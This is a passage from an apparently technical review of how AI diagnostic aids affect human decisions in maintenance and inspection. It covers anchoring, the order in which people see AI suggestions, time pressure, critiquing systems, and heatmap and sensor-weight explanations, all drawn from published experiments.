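### Measuring anchoring

When a diagnosis is a number, such as the days a bearing has left, researchers can measure the aid's influence with the weight of advice:

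weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a technician first estimates 30 days, the aid estimates 10 and the technician settles on 20, the weight of advice is (20 − 30) / (10 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the technician ignored the aid, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its answer. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they moved past it. It is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice.

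*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, although 0.5 would generally be rational for advice independent of their own estimate. But a technician should give more weight to an aid that is much more accurate than they are, and less to one that is worse, so a high weight alone doesn't show anchoring. When technicians see the suggestion first, they also make no initial estimate, so researchers have to compare people who saw the suggestion with others who didn't.

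For yes-or-no judgements, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, define anchoring as giving the aid's output too much weight relative to other evidence. Their model, written as odds, is

odds of damage = (prior odds)^γ × (ratio for own evidence)^α × (ratio for aid's output)^β

Each ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the bearing is damaged, divided by the same probability if the bearing is healthy. When all three exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs. Anchoring on the aid means β is greater than 1.

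For example, suppose a technician starts with even odds that a bearing is damaged, then finds clean grease and no noise, which are six times as likely if the bearing is healthy. The aid reports damage, a report it is four times as likely to give if the bearing is damaged. The odds of damage are then 1 × 1/6 × 4, or about 0.67, so the bearing is probably healthy. With a β of 2, the odds become 1 × 1/6 × 4², or about 2.7, and the technician replaces a bearing that is probably healthy.

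The model assumes that the technician's evidence and the aid's output are independent. If the technician mainly looks at a trend from the same accelerometer the aid uses, even a β of 1 counts that sensor's data twice.

### Does diagnosing first reduce anchoring?

The most relevant comparison of the two orders tested professionals, though in medicine rather than industry. For *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, and 19 completed the task. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI showed its confidence in every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image (suggestion-first). The other eight saw it after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise (human-first). The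 researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously examined the image had reported it.

The suggestion-first group accepted 71% of the AI's flagged findings and the human-first group 65%. The researchers also looked for a jump at the 60% threshold. A finding with 61% confidence has barely more support than one with 59%, so a sharp difference between them suggests that the flag influenced the radiologists. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points in the suggestion-first group and 11 in the human-first group. Since the human-first radiologists had made nearly all their decisions before they saw a flag, part of their jump must have another cause. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore probably a better estimate of anchoring than the 24-point jump.

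The anchoring occurred mostly on less important findings. When flagged findings needed immediate medical care, the radiologists accepted 67% of them if they saw the AI's suggestion first and 65% if they analysed the image first. For the other flagged findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the image more carefully when a mistake could endanger the animal. If technicians do the same, anchoring would be strongest on routine alerts.

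Anchoring had little effect on diagnostic performance. The suggestion-first group missed 16% of the findings that were present, and the human-first group missed 17%. Their overall accuracy was 91% and 90% respectively, compared with 94% for the AI alone. But accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been 93% accurate.

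The human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions, and revised about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They probably should have revised more. Each finding was either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The AI was about 4 points more accurate than the human-first group and disagreed with 11% of its final decisions, so the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of these disagreements, at least according to the earlier radiologists' majority view. Analysing the images first had reduced anchoring on the AI, but the radiologists then stuck to their own answers.

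Human-first radiologists also found the AI less useful. They said it helped with 17% of images, compared with 36% in the suggestion-first group, and rated it much lower for speed. Yet the median measured times per image were similar, at 139 seconds for human-first and 152 for suggestion-first. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six, so a study of this size could easily have missed a real difference.

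Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a larger effect among 199 online workers. They tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements at the moment of decision. In medicine, these include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out an alternative.

Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient in 75% of cases. One group had no AI, and another saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs: (1) they decided first and could revise their decision after seeing the AI's answer, (2) they waited 30 seconds for the answer, or (3) they had to click a button to see it.

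| Participants who picked the right ingredient | When the AI was wrong | Over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | 49% | 42% |

When the AI was wrong, people using designs that forced them to think chose correctly more than three times as often as those who saw the suggestion immediately, but still far less often than people without AI. The forcing designs didn't significantly improve overall performance. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of people who saw the suggestion immediately chose correctly, compared with 67% of those with a forcing design. The forcing designs therefore seem to have made people reject more of the AI's suggestions, including some that were right.

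The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a delay or a button. Participants also tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them catch more errors, so a plant that chose a workflow by staff preference might well choose the one with the most over-reliance.

Other comparisons of the two orders found small effects or none. Fogliato and colleagues mention an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which deciding first improved overall performance only marginally. In a separate 2021 experiment, Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders.

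Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the re-arrest experiment and concluded that this null result concealed two opposite effects. They look at cases in which a person's unaided answer differs from the AI's, and calculate how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would side with the AI. They then separate two kinds of loss:

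reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R0)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R0)

R is the ideal decision-maker's average score, and B is the score people achieved. Rm is the score of someone who sides with the AI as often as people did but picks the best cases for doing so. R0 is the score from always following either the AI or the unaided person, whichever is better.

Suppose a technician and an aid disagree 100 times, and the technician should ideally follow the aid in 60 particular cases. A technician who follows it 80 times has a reliance loss, even if those 80 include all 60. A technician who follows it exactly 60 times, but in the wrong cases, has only a discrimination loss.

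In the re-arrest data, when people decided first, they followed the AI closer to the right number of times (a lower reliance loss) but were slightly worse at recognising when it was right (a higher discrimination loss). This fits the meal experiment, where forcing people to think made them reject the AI more often in general. To get better at recognising when the AI is right, people probably need more evidence, such as a test on the machine, or perhaps an explanation of the diagnosis.

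### More time and less time

If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too early, giving them more time should reduce it, even when they see the suggestion immediately. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers, who used data on students' study habits and families to predict whether each student would pass a class. The AI's prediction was always visible. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early.

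In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction to create errors that participants should be able to recognise. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. On average, each additional second increased disagreement by about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8).

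In a larger experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tried to allocate time where it would help most. One group had 25 seconds per case when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. A second group had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Two other groups had the same average time, but their time did not depend on the AI's confidence. The last group had 25 seconds per case and worked without AI.

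Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all five groups. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people who had extra time and knew why they had it were right in 43.8% of cases, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI and 61.8% among people without AI. Extra time alone made little difference and may even have backfired, because people who got it without a reason agreed less with the AI's high-confidence predictions, perhaps because they had come to distrust it.

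These experiments varied how much time people had, but not whether they saw the model's diagnosis before or after their own analysis. They suggest that adding a delay to the screen isn't enough to remove anchoring, although people need some minimum time to act on their doubts.

Rosbach and colleagues studied time pressure among specialists. Twenty-eight pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images in two rounds. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Everyone worked unaided in the first round and had an AI's estimate in the second, at least two weeks later, so this experiment doesn't compare seeing the AI's answer before and after one's own analysis either.

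The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. In a statistical model, the experts' earlier estimates had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41 without the countdown, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts anchored on the AI, and did so more strongly under time pressure.

Part of this shift could have occurred without anchoring. An expert whose first estimate for an image was far too high would probably come closer to the truth on a second look, and therefore closer to the AI's estimate if the AI was roughly right. Since no group repeated the task without AI, the experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from the AI's influence. The effect of a second look could be larger under time pressure, because the first estimates were less accurate and had more room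 to improve.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum tumour content for one kind of DNA test. Experts followed the AI from the correct side to the wrong one in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), and from the wrong side to the correct one in 29. The AI improved the average estimate without clearly improving decisions based on the estimates. A maintenance aid could have the same problem if it predicts equipment's remaining life better on average but makes its largest errors near the point where a repair becomes worthwhile.

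Experts made 19 harmful switches with time pressure and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that time pressure makes mistakes more serious. More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, while those who felt more confident when working with the AI gave it more.

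### Suggestions on request and critics

Suggestions can influence which data people look at as well as how they interpret the data. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, showed this with 30 airline pilots rerouting flights around bad weather. Ten pilots drew their own routes, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set. The last ten had the other two groups' tools, but the computer also suggested a route to them as soon as the problem appeared.

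In one case the computer made a poor suggestion. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. Four of the ten pilots who received the suggestion automatically chose this route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and one of the ten who drew their own routes. These differences could be due to chance, but they are in the order one would expect from anchoring.

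Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who drew their own. Four of the pilots with the suggestion still chose the poor route, and one of these four told the experimenters afterwards that he would prefer a western route.

Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. In an earlier case, pilots who drew their route leg by leg had to zoom in on the map where the route passed close to a storm, which made them consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion, 18 looked at it on a map of the whole country and concluded it seemed fine. The same could happen with the bearing. A technician who has to work out the diagnosis will look at the vibration spectrum, while one who receives it may look only at the alarm page.

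But working alone also led to mistakes. In another case, the best route went north of a storm, with a tailwind. Four of the ten pilots without suggestions went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three of the four had not looked at the winds. Only one of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions made this mistake.

The same research group repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, as described in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Dispatchers plan and follow flights from the ground, so their work is more like a control-room operator's than a radiologist's is. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, which covers both the pilots and the dispatchers, concludes that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation as well as which solution they choose. A poor suggestion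 can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

A critiquing system, or critic, avoids giving an early suggestion. In *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, Hagglund (1993) describes how the user proposes a decision and the system then reviews it, pointing out risks, improvements or alternatives. According to DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, critics can work with limited knowledge, which makes them suitable for open-ended problems that no system could solve completely. For example, a critic can point out that a proposed diagnosis can't explain a pump's high temperature without knowing what is wrong with the pump.

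In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested a critic with medical technologists who had to identify antibodies. Over four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often than the group with no decision support. This shows that a critic can be better than no support, but not that it is better than showing the same system's diagnosis first. The design also can't separate the effect of the critic's comments from that of knowing that software will review one's answer.

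At Enbridge, a software critic given only the pipeline's elevation profile could have flagged that the land around Marshall was too flat for a vapour bubble to be likely. The staff might have dismissed this too, but it would have challenged their explanation directly, whereas another leak alarm only repeated what they had already explained away.

### When the better order switches

Whether suggestion-first or human-first gives better final diagnoses depends on how often the model is right. If q is the model's accuracy, h1 the chance that a person ends up right when the model is right, and h0 the chance that they end up right when it is wrong, then

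final accuracy = q × h1 + (1 − q) × h0

In an example with invented values, people who diagnose first catch many more of the model's errors than people who see its suggestion first (h0 = 0.75 against 0.55), but they reject a right diagnosis slightly more often (h1 = 0.96 against 0.99).

| Model accuracy (q) | Final accuracy, suggestion-first | Final accuracy, human-first |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85.8% | 89.7% |
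| 80% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| 87% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 95% | 96.8% | 95.0% |

The two orders are equally good when the gain from catching errors equals the loss from rejecting right diagnoses:

0.20 × (1 − q) = 0.03 × q, so q = 0.20 / 0.23 ≈ 0.87

Human-first is better below 87%, and suggestion-first is better above it. The differences are small near this point, which may be one reason experiments so often find no overall effect.

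The published results allow a rough version of the same calculation. For the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to agree most, h1 and h0 were 0.96 and 0.62 with suggestion-first, and 0.94 and 0.66 with human-first. The switch is then at about 67%, well below the AI's overall accuracy of 94%, so suggestion-first should do slightly better, as it did. But the margins of error are as large as the differences, so the 67% is little more than an illustration. In the meal experiment, the same calculation with all three forcing designs combined gives a switch at about 79%, close to the simulated AI's accuracy of 75%, which fits the finding that overall performance hardly differed.

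For a plant, q has to be the share of correct diagnoses among those that technicians see. The aid in the pump example was right about 95% of all pumps, but technicians saw only its alerts, and 27% of these were correct. With q at 27%, human-first would be much better on the invented values of h1 and h0, whereas 95% would seem to favour suggestion-first. But those values would also change, because technicians who receive mostly false alerts soon stop accepting them.

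The formula also treats all errors as equally costly. If the model mainly fails on unusual faults, and a misdiagnosis there costs five times as much as one on a routine fault, the switch moves to

q = (5 × 0.20) / (5 × 0.20 + 0.03) ≈ 0.97

A plant with a 95% accurate aid would then do better with human-first, even though it would get slightly more diagnoses wrong.

### A stopped production line and a plant upset

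None of the experiments described here on the order of analysis tested maintenance technicians or control-room operators. The pilots and dispatchers come closest, but they were choosing routes, not diagnosing faults. Whether the results apply to a plant therefore depends on which features of the tasks matter, and delay is the most obvious one.

Suppose a production line has stopped, each minute of downtime costs $500, and a wrong diagnosis adds an hour, or $30,000. With the invented values above and an aid that is right 80% of the time, having the technician analyse the fault before seeing the aid's diagnosis raises final accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. This saves an average of $480 per stoppage, less than the cost of one minute of downtime. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the average saving is $1,860, the cost of nearly four minutes.

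A full unaided analysis would therefore often be too expensive while the line is stopped. But a technician could select a likely fault from a list in 30 seconds, at a cost of $250, before seeing the aid's answer. This might cost nothing if they do it while walking to the machine or waiting for someone to disconnect the power. However, a hasty guess would probably help less than a careful diagnosis, and might still make the technician reluctant to change their mind.

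A technician can also test the diagnosis, which the radiologists could not. If a two-minute measurement settles the question, the order matters less, provided the technician takes the measurement regardless of which diagnosis they saw first. Having the technician analyse first is more useful when the only way to confirm a diagnosis is to dismantle the machine, because starting from the wrong one is then expensive.

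In a plant upset, where pressures or temperatures leave their normal range and keep changing, waiting for a diagnosis could endanger people. Operators may be able to reduce the load or shut down a unit before anyone knows the cause. As written, Enbridge's ten-minute shutdown rule followed this approach. Once the plant is in a safe state, operators have time to analyse the fault themselves before looking at the aid's diagnosis.

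Some upsets have no single action that is safe for every possible cause. If the right response to one fault makes another worse, operators need a diagnosis quickly, which strengthens the case for showing the AI's suggestion first. Time pressure also made the pathologists' unaided estimates less accurate, so an operator's own first diagnosis may be less valuable in an emergency than in a calm experiment. A crew could divide the work, with one operator reading the AI's diagnosis while another studies the raw trends and states a conclusion before hearing what the AI suggested. This would preserve an independent judgement without delaying the response, but it would occupy an operator when the crew may have none to spare.

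A restart is a better time to have staff analyse the problem first, or to have the model critique their diagnosis, because the plant is already stopped and a mistake can do great damage. Enbridge could have required staff to record their explanation and the evidence for it before each restart, which would have taken minutes.

A plant could find out which order suits it by randomly assigning cases to suggestion-first or human-first, but this would be slow in ordinary operation. At the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference in final accuracy between 90.2% and 91.8% takes roughly 5,000 cases per order. In a simulator, trainers control whether the aid is right, so they can separately measure operators' accuracy when it is right (h1) and when it is wrong (h0). Distinguishing an h0 of 0.55 from one of 0.75 takes only about 90 wrong diagnoses per order, and distinguishing an h1 of 0.99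 from one of 0.96 takes about 430 right ones. The trainers would need more if each operator handles many cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The plant could then combine the results with its own aid's accuracy to estimate final accuracy under each order. It wouldn't have to repeat the whole trial when the vendor improves the model, unless the operators' trust in it also changes.

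## Explanations: whether they help people catch errors

Designers can make an aid that reports "outer-ring damage, 80% likely" also show its evidence, hoping that technicians will notice when the diagnosis is wrong. Technicians' success at this seems to depend largely on how much work it takes to check the evidence.

### What an aid can display

| Kind of explanation | Example for the cooling-water pump | What the technician can check |
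|---|---|---|
| Marked location | A box around the 90-hertz peak in the vibration spectrum | Whether the marked spot looks abnormal |
| Sensor contributions | "Vibration 59 points, temperature 19 points" | Whether these sensors are working |
| Rule | "If vibration and temperature both exceed their limits, report damage" | Whether the readings meet the conditions |
| Confidence figure | "80% likely" | Nothing about this particular pump |
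| Similar past cases | Spectra from three other pumps, with photographs of their opened bearings | Whether the cases really are similar |

The usual way to mark a location on a photograph is with a heatmap, which colours some areas more strongly than others. Two kinds look alike but show different things. A saliency map colours the areas that most influenced the model's classification. An anomaly heatmap colours the areas where a product looks different from a faultless one, so it describes the product more directly.

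Sensor contributions often come from a method called SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a result among contributors. Suppose the aid puts the risk of damage at 2% with no readings from the pump, 50% with only the vibration reading, 10% with only the temperature and 80% with both. Vibration adds 48 points if the calculation includes it first and 70 if it comes second, an average of 59. Temperature adds 8 or 30 points, an average of 19. The two averages add up to the whole rise from 2% to 80%.

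These numbers correctly describe how the model arrived at 80%, but they would be the same if the bearing were healthy and a loose accelerometer had produced the vibration reading.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who follow wrong suggestions are often making a choice. They weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Expressed in money, a check pays if

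w × d × L > k

where w is the share of diagnoses that are wrong, d the share of wrong diagnoses that the check would expose, L the cost of acting on a wrong one and k the cost of the check.

Suppose 5% of an AI aid's diagnoses are wrong, and acting on a wrong one wastes $2,000. A check that exposes every error then saves $100 on average. If diagnosing a pump from scratch takes three hours and costs $180 in wages, the check costs more than it saves, and a technician who simply follows the aid is acting sensibly. If an explanation lets the technician confirm the diagnosis in ten minutes, for $10, checking is worth the money. But if that shorter check exposes only one in 20 of the errors, it saves just $5 on average, less than it costs. A useful explanation therefore has to make checking cheaper without making it much less effective.

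Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could catch the error.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route did not change how often people followed a wrong suggestion. In the largest mazes, which took much more work to solve, the route reduced over-reliance. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium-sized mazes too, so their account doesn't reliably predict where the benefit begins. Explanations that took less effort to check reduced over-reliance more. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

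Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation made verification possible, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation achieved the same. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations made verification possible, apparently already knowing the studies' results.

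They also point out that some answers are easy to verify in only one direction. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Likewise, someone who looks at a marked crack can confirm that a part is damaged, but if the marked spot is intact, the damage may be elsewhere.

### Heatmaps for circuit boards

The best evidence from industrial staff comes from an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave each of 48 workers 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs, or about ten seconds per board. The workers had almost 14 years' experience on average and knew the products.

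Every worker saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. They knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. According to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues, workers could always compare the board with a photograph of a faultless one, as is normal at Siemens. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that marked suspected defects.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards workers approved and the share of defective boards they rejected. Someone who approved every board would score 50%. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). The number of boards each worker got wrong can also be calculated from the published rates.

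| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards approved, out of 28 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected, out of 172 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 3 |

Workers who had only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone. With heatmaps, workers did slightly better than the AI on average, and 73% of them beat it. They approved about as many defective boards as the AI but rejected fewer good ones.

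Workers with heatmaps also overruled more of the AI's wrong predictions (96.9%, compared with 86.4% for workers with only the score). But the AI made just five mistakes in 200 boards, so workers with heatmaps caught only about half an error more each. The larger difference was on the 195 correct predictions, where workers with only the score wrongly overruled about 13 and workers with heatmaps about three. Almost all of the gain therefore came from reducing under-reliance.

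The AI had flagged at least four of the five defective boards that a typical worker approved when shown only the score. A low score doesn't show where to look, and a worker who searches the board for a few seconds and finds nothing may conclude that the AI is wrong. A heatmap lets the worker compare one spot with the reference photograph and see whether the AI has flagged dust instead of a defect.

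In the factory study, workers with heatmaps agreed more with the AI's right predictions and less with its wrong ones. This suggests that the heatmaps didn't improve performance just by making people trust the AI more. More trust would improve performance whenever the AI is better than the person, even if nobody caught more errors.

It better fits the same paper's second experiment, in which 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those without them overruled 57.7%. The radiologists with heatmaps made fewer mistakes overall because they followed more of the correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%).

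The AI made only about five mistakes on the X-rays as well, so the drop in caught errors could be due to chance. A real difference between the two tasks is also plausible, because the radiologists' heatmaps marked the areas that mattered most to the model rather than deviations from a healthy lung, and the radiologists had no picture of the same patient without a lesion to compare with.

The factory result has a similar weakness. All 48 workers faced the same handful of AI mistakes, so the improvement in catching them could depend on those particular boards. Defects were also more common in the experiment, at 14% of boards, than on the job. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the score alone made workers better or worse than they would have been unaided. A test on several hundred of the AI's actual mistakes would provide much stronger evidence on error-catching.

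### Misplaced marks in a chocolate factory

Unlike Senoner and colleagues, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) varied heatmap quality in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. They ran two experiments simulating inspections in a chocolate factory, each with 30 people from a university participant pool in Dresden.

Each picture showed a mould with 81 chocolate bars, one of which might have a small flaw. Participants first saw a message saying whether an AI had classified the mould as faulty, then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed flaw. The researchers wrote the messages and placed the boxes to control when each was wrong. The AI missed the flaw in 10% of trials and raised a false alarm in another 10%. In a further 10%, it correctly classified the mould as faulty, but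 the box marked an intact bar.

In the second experiment, all the flaws were fractures, the kind that participants had found hardest to see in the first.

| Mould and AI output | Participants' errors without boxes | Participants' errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty; AI right, box on the flaw | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty; AI right, box on an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Faulty; AI missed the flaw, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
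| Intact; AI raised a false alarm, box on an intact bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Intact; AI right, no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. A correctly placed box almost eliminated errors, while a misplaced one nearly doubled them, even though the AI had classified the mould correctly. Many participants evidently checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong, decided that the whole mould was fine and so rejected the AI's classification.

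Eye tracking supports this account. When the box was misplaced, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, versus 2.6 seconds in the same trials without a box. They looked at the actual flaw in 54% of these trials, down from 75% without the box. Unlike the AutoCAMS students who opened the relevant readings without taking them in, many of these participants never looked at the evidence. But they varied widely, and only a few almost stopped searching.

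The boxes did not significantly help participants catch the AI's errors, though they did let them dismiss false alarms about a second faster. Across all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% because most boxes were in the right place.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often a box can be misplaced before it does more harm than good. On moulds that the AI correctly classified as faulty, a correct box reduced errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one added 24.8. If m is the share of misplaced boxes, the two effects cancel when

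30.8 × (1 − m) = 24.8 × m, so m ≈ 55%

This is a generous limit, but it assumes that people would react to each box the same way however often the boxes were wrong. It also treats all flaws as equally important. A real system may misplace its boxes mainly when flaws are unusual, and inspectors are also least likely to find those flaws on their own.

Making marks more conspicuous doesn't solve the problem. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment with radiological images in which a full circle around a suspected tumour helped people find tumours inside it more than a dashed circle or two bars did, but also made them worse at finding tumours elsewhere. In mammography, marks helped less able readers but made the most able ones perform worse. A plant that introduces heatmaps to help its new inspectors might therefore cause its best inspectors to miss more.

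### What 68 studies of saliency maps found

The Siemens gain looks unusually large compared with the rest of the research. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people who had the maps with people who had no explanation. Of these 47, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because many studies found different effects in different conditions. They also don't measure the size of each effect, so the most common result shouldn't be taken as the overall answer.

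Müller separates the studies by the kind of task. In some, people had to judge the AI, for example by working out whether it relied on a misleading detail. Saliency maps often helped with this, mostly when the AI was wrong. In others, people had to judge the image itself, as an inspector does. The maps rarely helped with that, and only when the AI was right.

This suggests that saliency maps could help engineers more before an aid goes into use than they help inspectors afterwards. An engineer who sees that a model classifies pumps by the label on their housing has found a serious fault. When a map highlights the right part of a pump, an inspector can tell which area influenced the classification, but not whether the classification is correct. Müller notes that in several studies the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong classifications. People also tended to assume that the AI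 was right if the map highlighted an informative area.

In one study, medical experts with saliency maps reported disease in healthy patients more often. In another, the maps didn't help experts classify sonar images of mines. Maps were more useful when people had to find the right place to look. Chess players chose better moves with one type of map, but worse moves with two other types. Maps given as feedback during training also helped people learn to tell similar categories apart, and this improvement lasted into a later test.

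Heatmaps may have worked so well at Siemens because inspecting a circuit board is mostly about finding the right place to look. An experienced worker who looks at the spot where a component is missing will usually recognise the problem. Only six of the 68 studies in Müller's review tested experts in the field, and most used everyday pictures that anyone could classify. The review also left out graphs and time series, so it has no direct evidence on vibration spectra or control-room trends.

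### Sensor weights in condition-based maintenance

Technicians who maintain hydraulic systems based on their measured condition usually work with sensor readings rather than photographs. *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) tested whether transparency, the human-factors term for disclosing how an aid reached its conclusion, helps in this work. The participants were 24 chemical-engineering students at the University of Toronto, ten of whom had worked in process operations.

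In each of 48 trials, the students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler was normal, slightly faulty or failing. The aid suggested an answer, which was wrong in eight trials. The students had learned a fixed procedure for finding the answer themselves. They looked up five sensor readings, compared each with a threshold to get the probabilities of the three states, and averaged the results.

Every student completed 12 trials with each of four versions of the screen: a basic version, one that added the weight the aid had given to each reading, one that added the if-then rules behind its answer, and one that added both. In half of the trials where the aid was wrong, it had used the wrong readings, and in the other half it had given the readings the wrong weights. A student who remembered the rules from training could in principle spot both kinds of error from the weights.

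None of the additions significantly changed how often students judged the component correctly, followed right suggestions or rejected wrong ones. Trust, workload and response time didn't change significantly either.

The experiment was too small to show that weights are useless. Each student saw only two wrong suggestions per version. The odds of rejecting a wrong suggestion were 1.43 times as high with the weights as without them, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the published standard error runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, so the weights could have helped considerably or done some harm. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues also simplified the model to five readings per component so that students could manage the task, and they acknowledge that this may have hidden a benefit.

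Still, the result fits the view that explanations help people catch errors when they make checking easier. The students already had a procedure that gave the right answer whatever the aid suggested. They could see from the weights that the aid had gone wrong, but they would still have had to look up and average the five readings to find the correct state. At Siemens, the heatmap let workers glance at one spot instead of searching the whole board.

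Most lists of sensor weights are also hard for technicians to check. A technician can read on the screen that vibration contributed 59 points, but to judge whether that is reasonable for this pump, they would need to know what the model should have done, which requires most of the knowledge that goes into a diagnosis. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) similarly argues that data scientists can interpret such lists, but operators on a factory floor can rarely act on them.

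However, the list can be quick to check when the technician has information that the model lacks. For example, if the list shows that a diagnosis depends almost entirely on a temperature sensor that failed last week, a technician who knows about the failure can dismiss the diagnosis in seconds.

Designers could also use localised evidence, which worked for circuit boards, with sensor data. For the pump, the aid could mark the 90 hertz peak in the spectrum and show the knock frequency expected from outer-ring damage, given the bearing's dimensions and speed. If the two don't match, the technician can see at once that the evidence for this diagnosis is weak. If they match, a measurement with a portable meter would show whether the accelerometer can be trusted. This seems more promising than a list of weights, but the Siemens experiment tested photographs, and nobody seems to have tested the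 same approach with technicians using vibration data.

### Confidence figures and similar cases

A confidence figure can help people decide which diagnoses to check, although it doesn't make the checking easier. Suppose ten out of 100 diagnoses are wrong, and the aid marks 20 of the 100 as uncertain, including seven of the wrong ones. A technician who has time to check 20 diagnoses will come across seven errors by choosing the uncertain ones, but only two on average by choosing at random. The other three errors are among the 80 diagnoses that the aid didn't mark as uncertain.

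The benefit depends on calibration, meaning that about 80% of diagnoses given with 80% confidence should be right. A drifting sensor can make the stated confidence unreliable.

The Siemens quality score, which was similar to a confidence score, did not by itself bring experienced workers up to the AI's level. Knowing that the AI was uncertain only partly helped Rastogi and colleagues' participants, even with extra time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of studies with clinicians, found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects.

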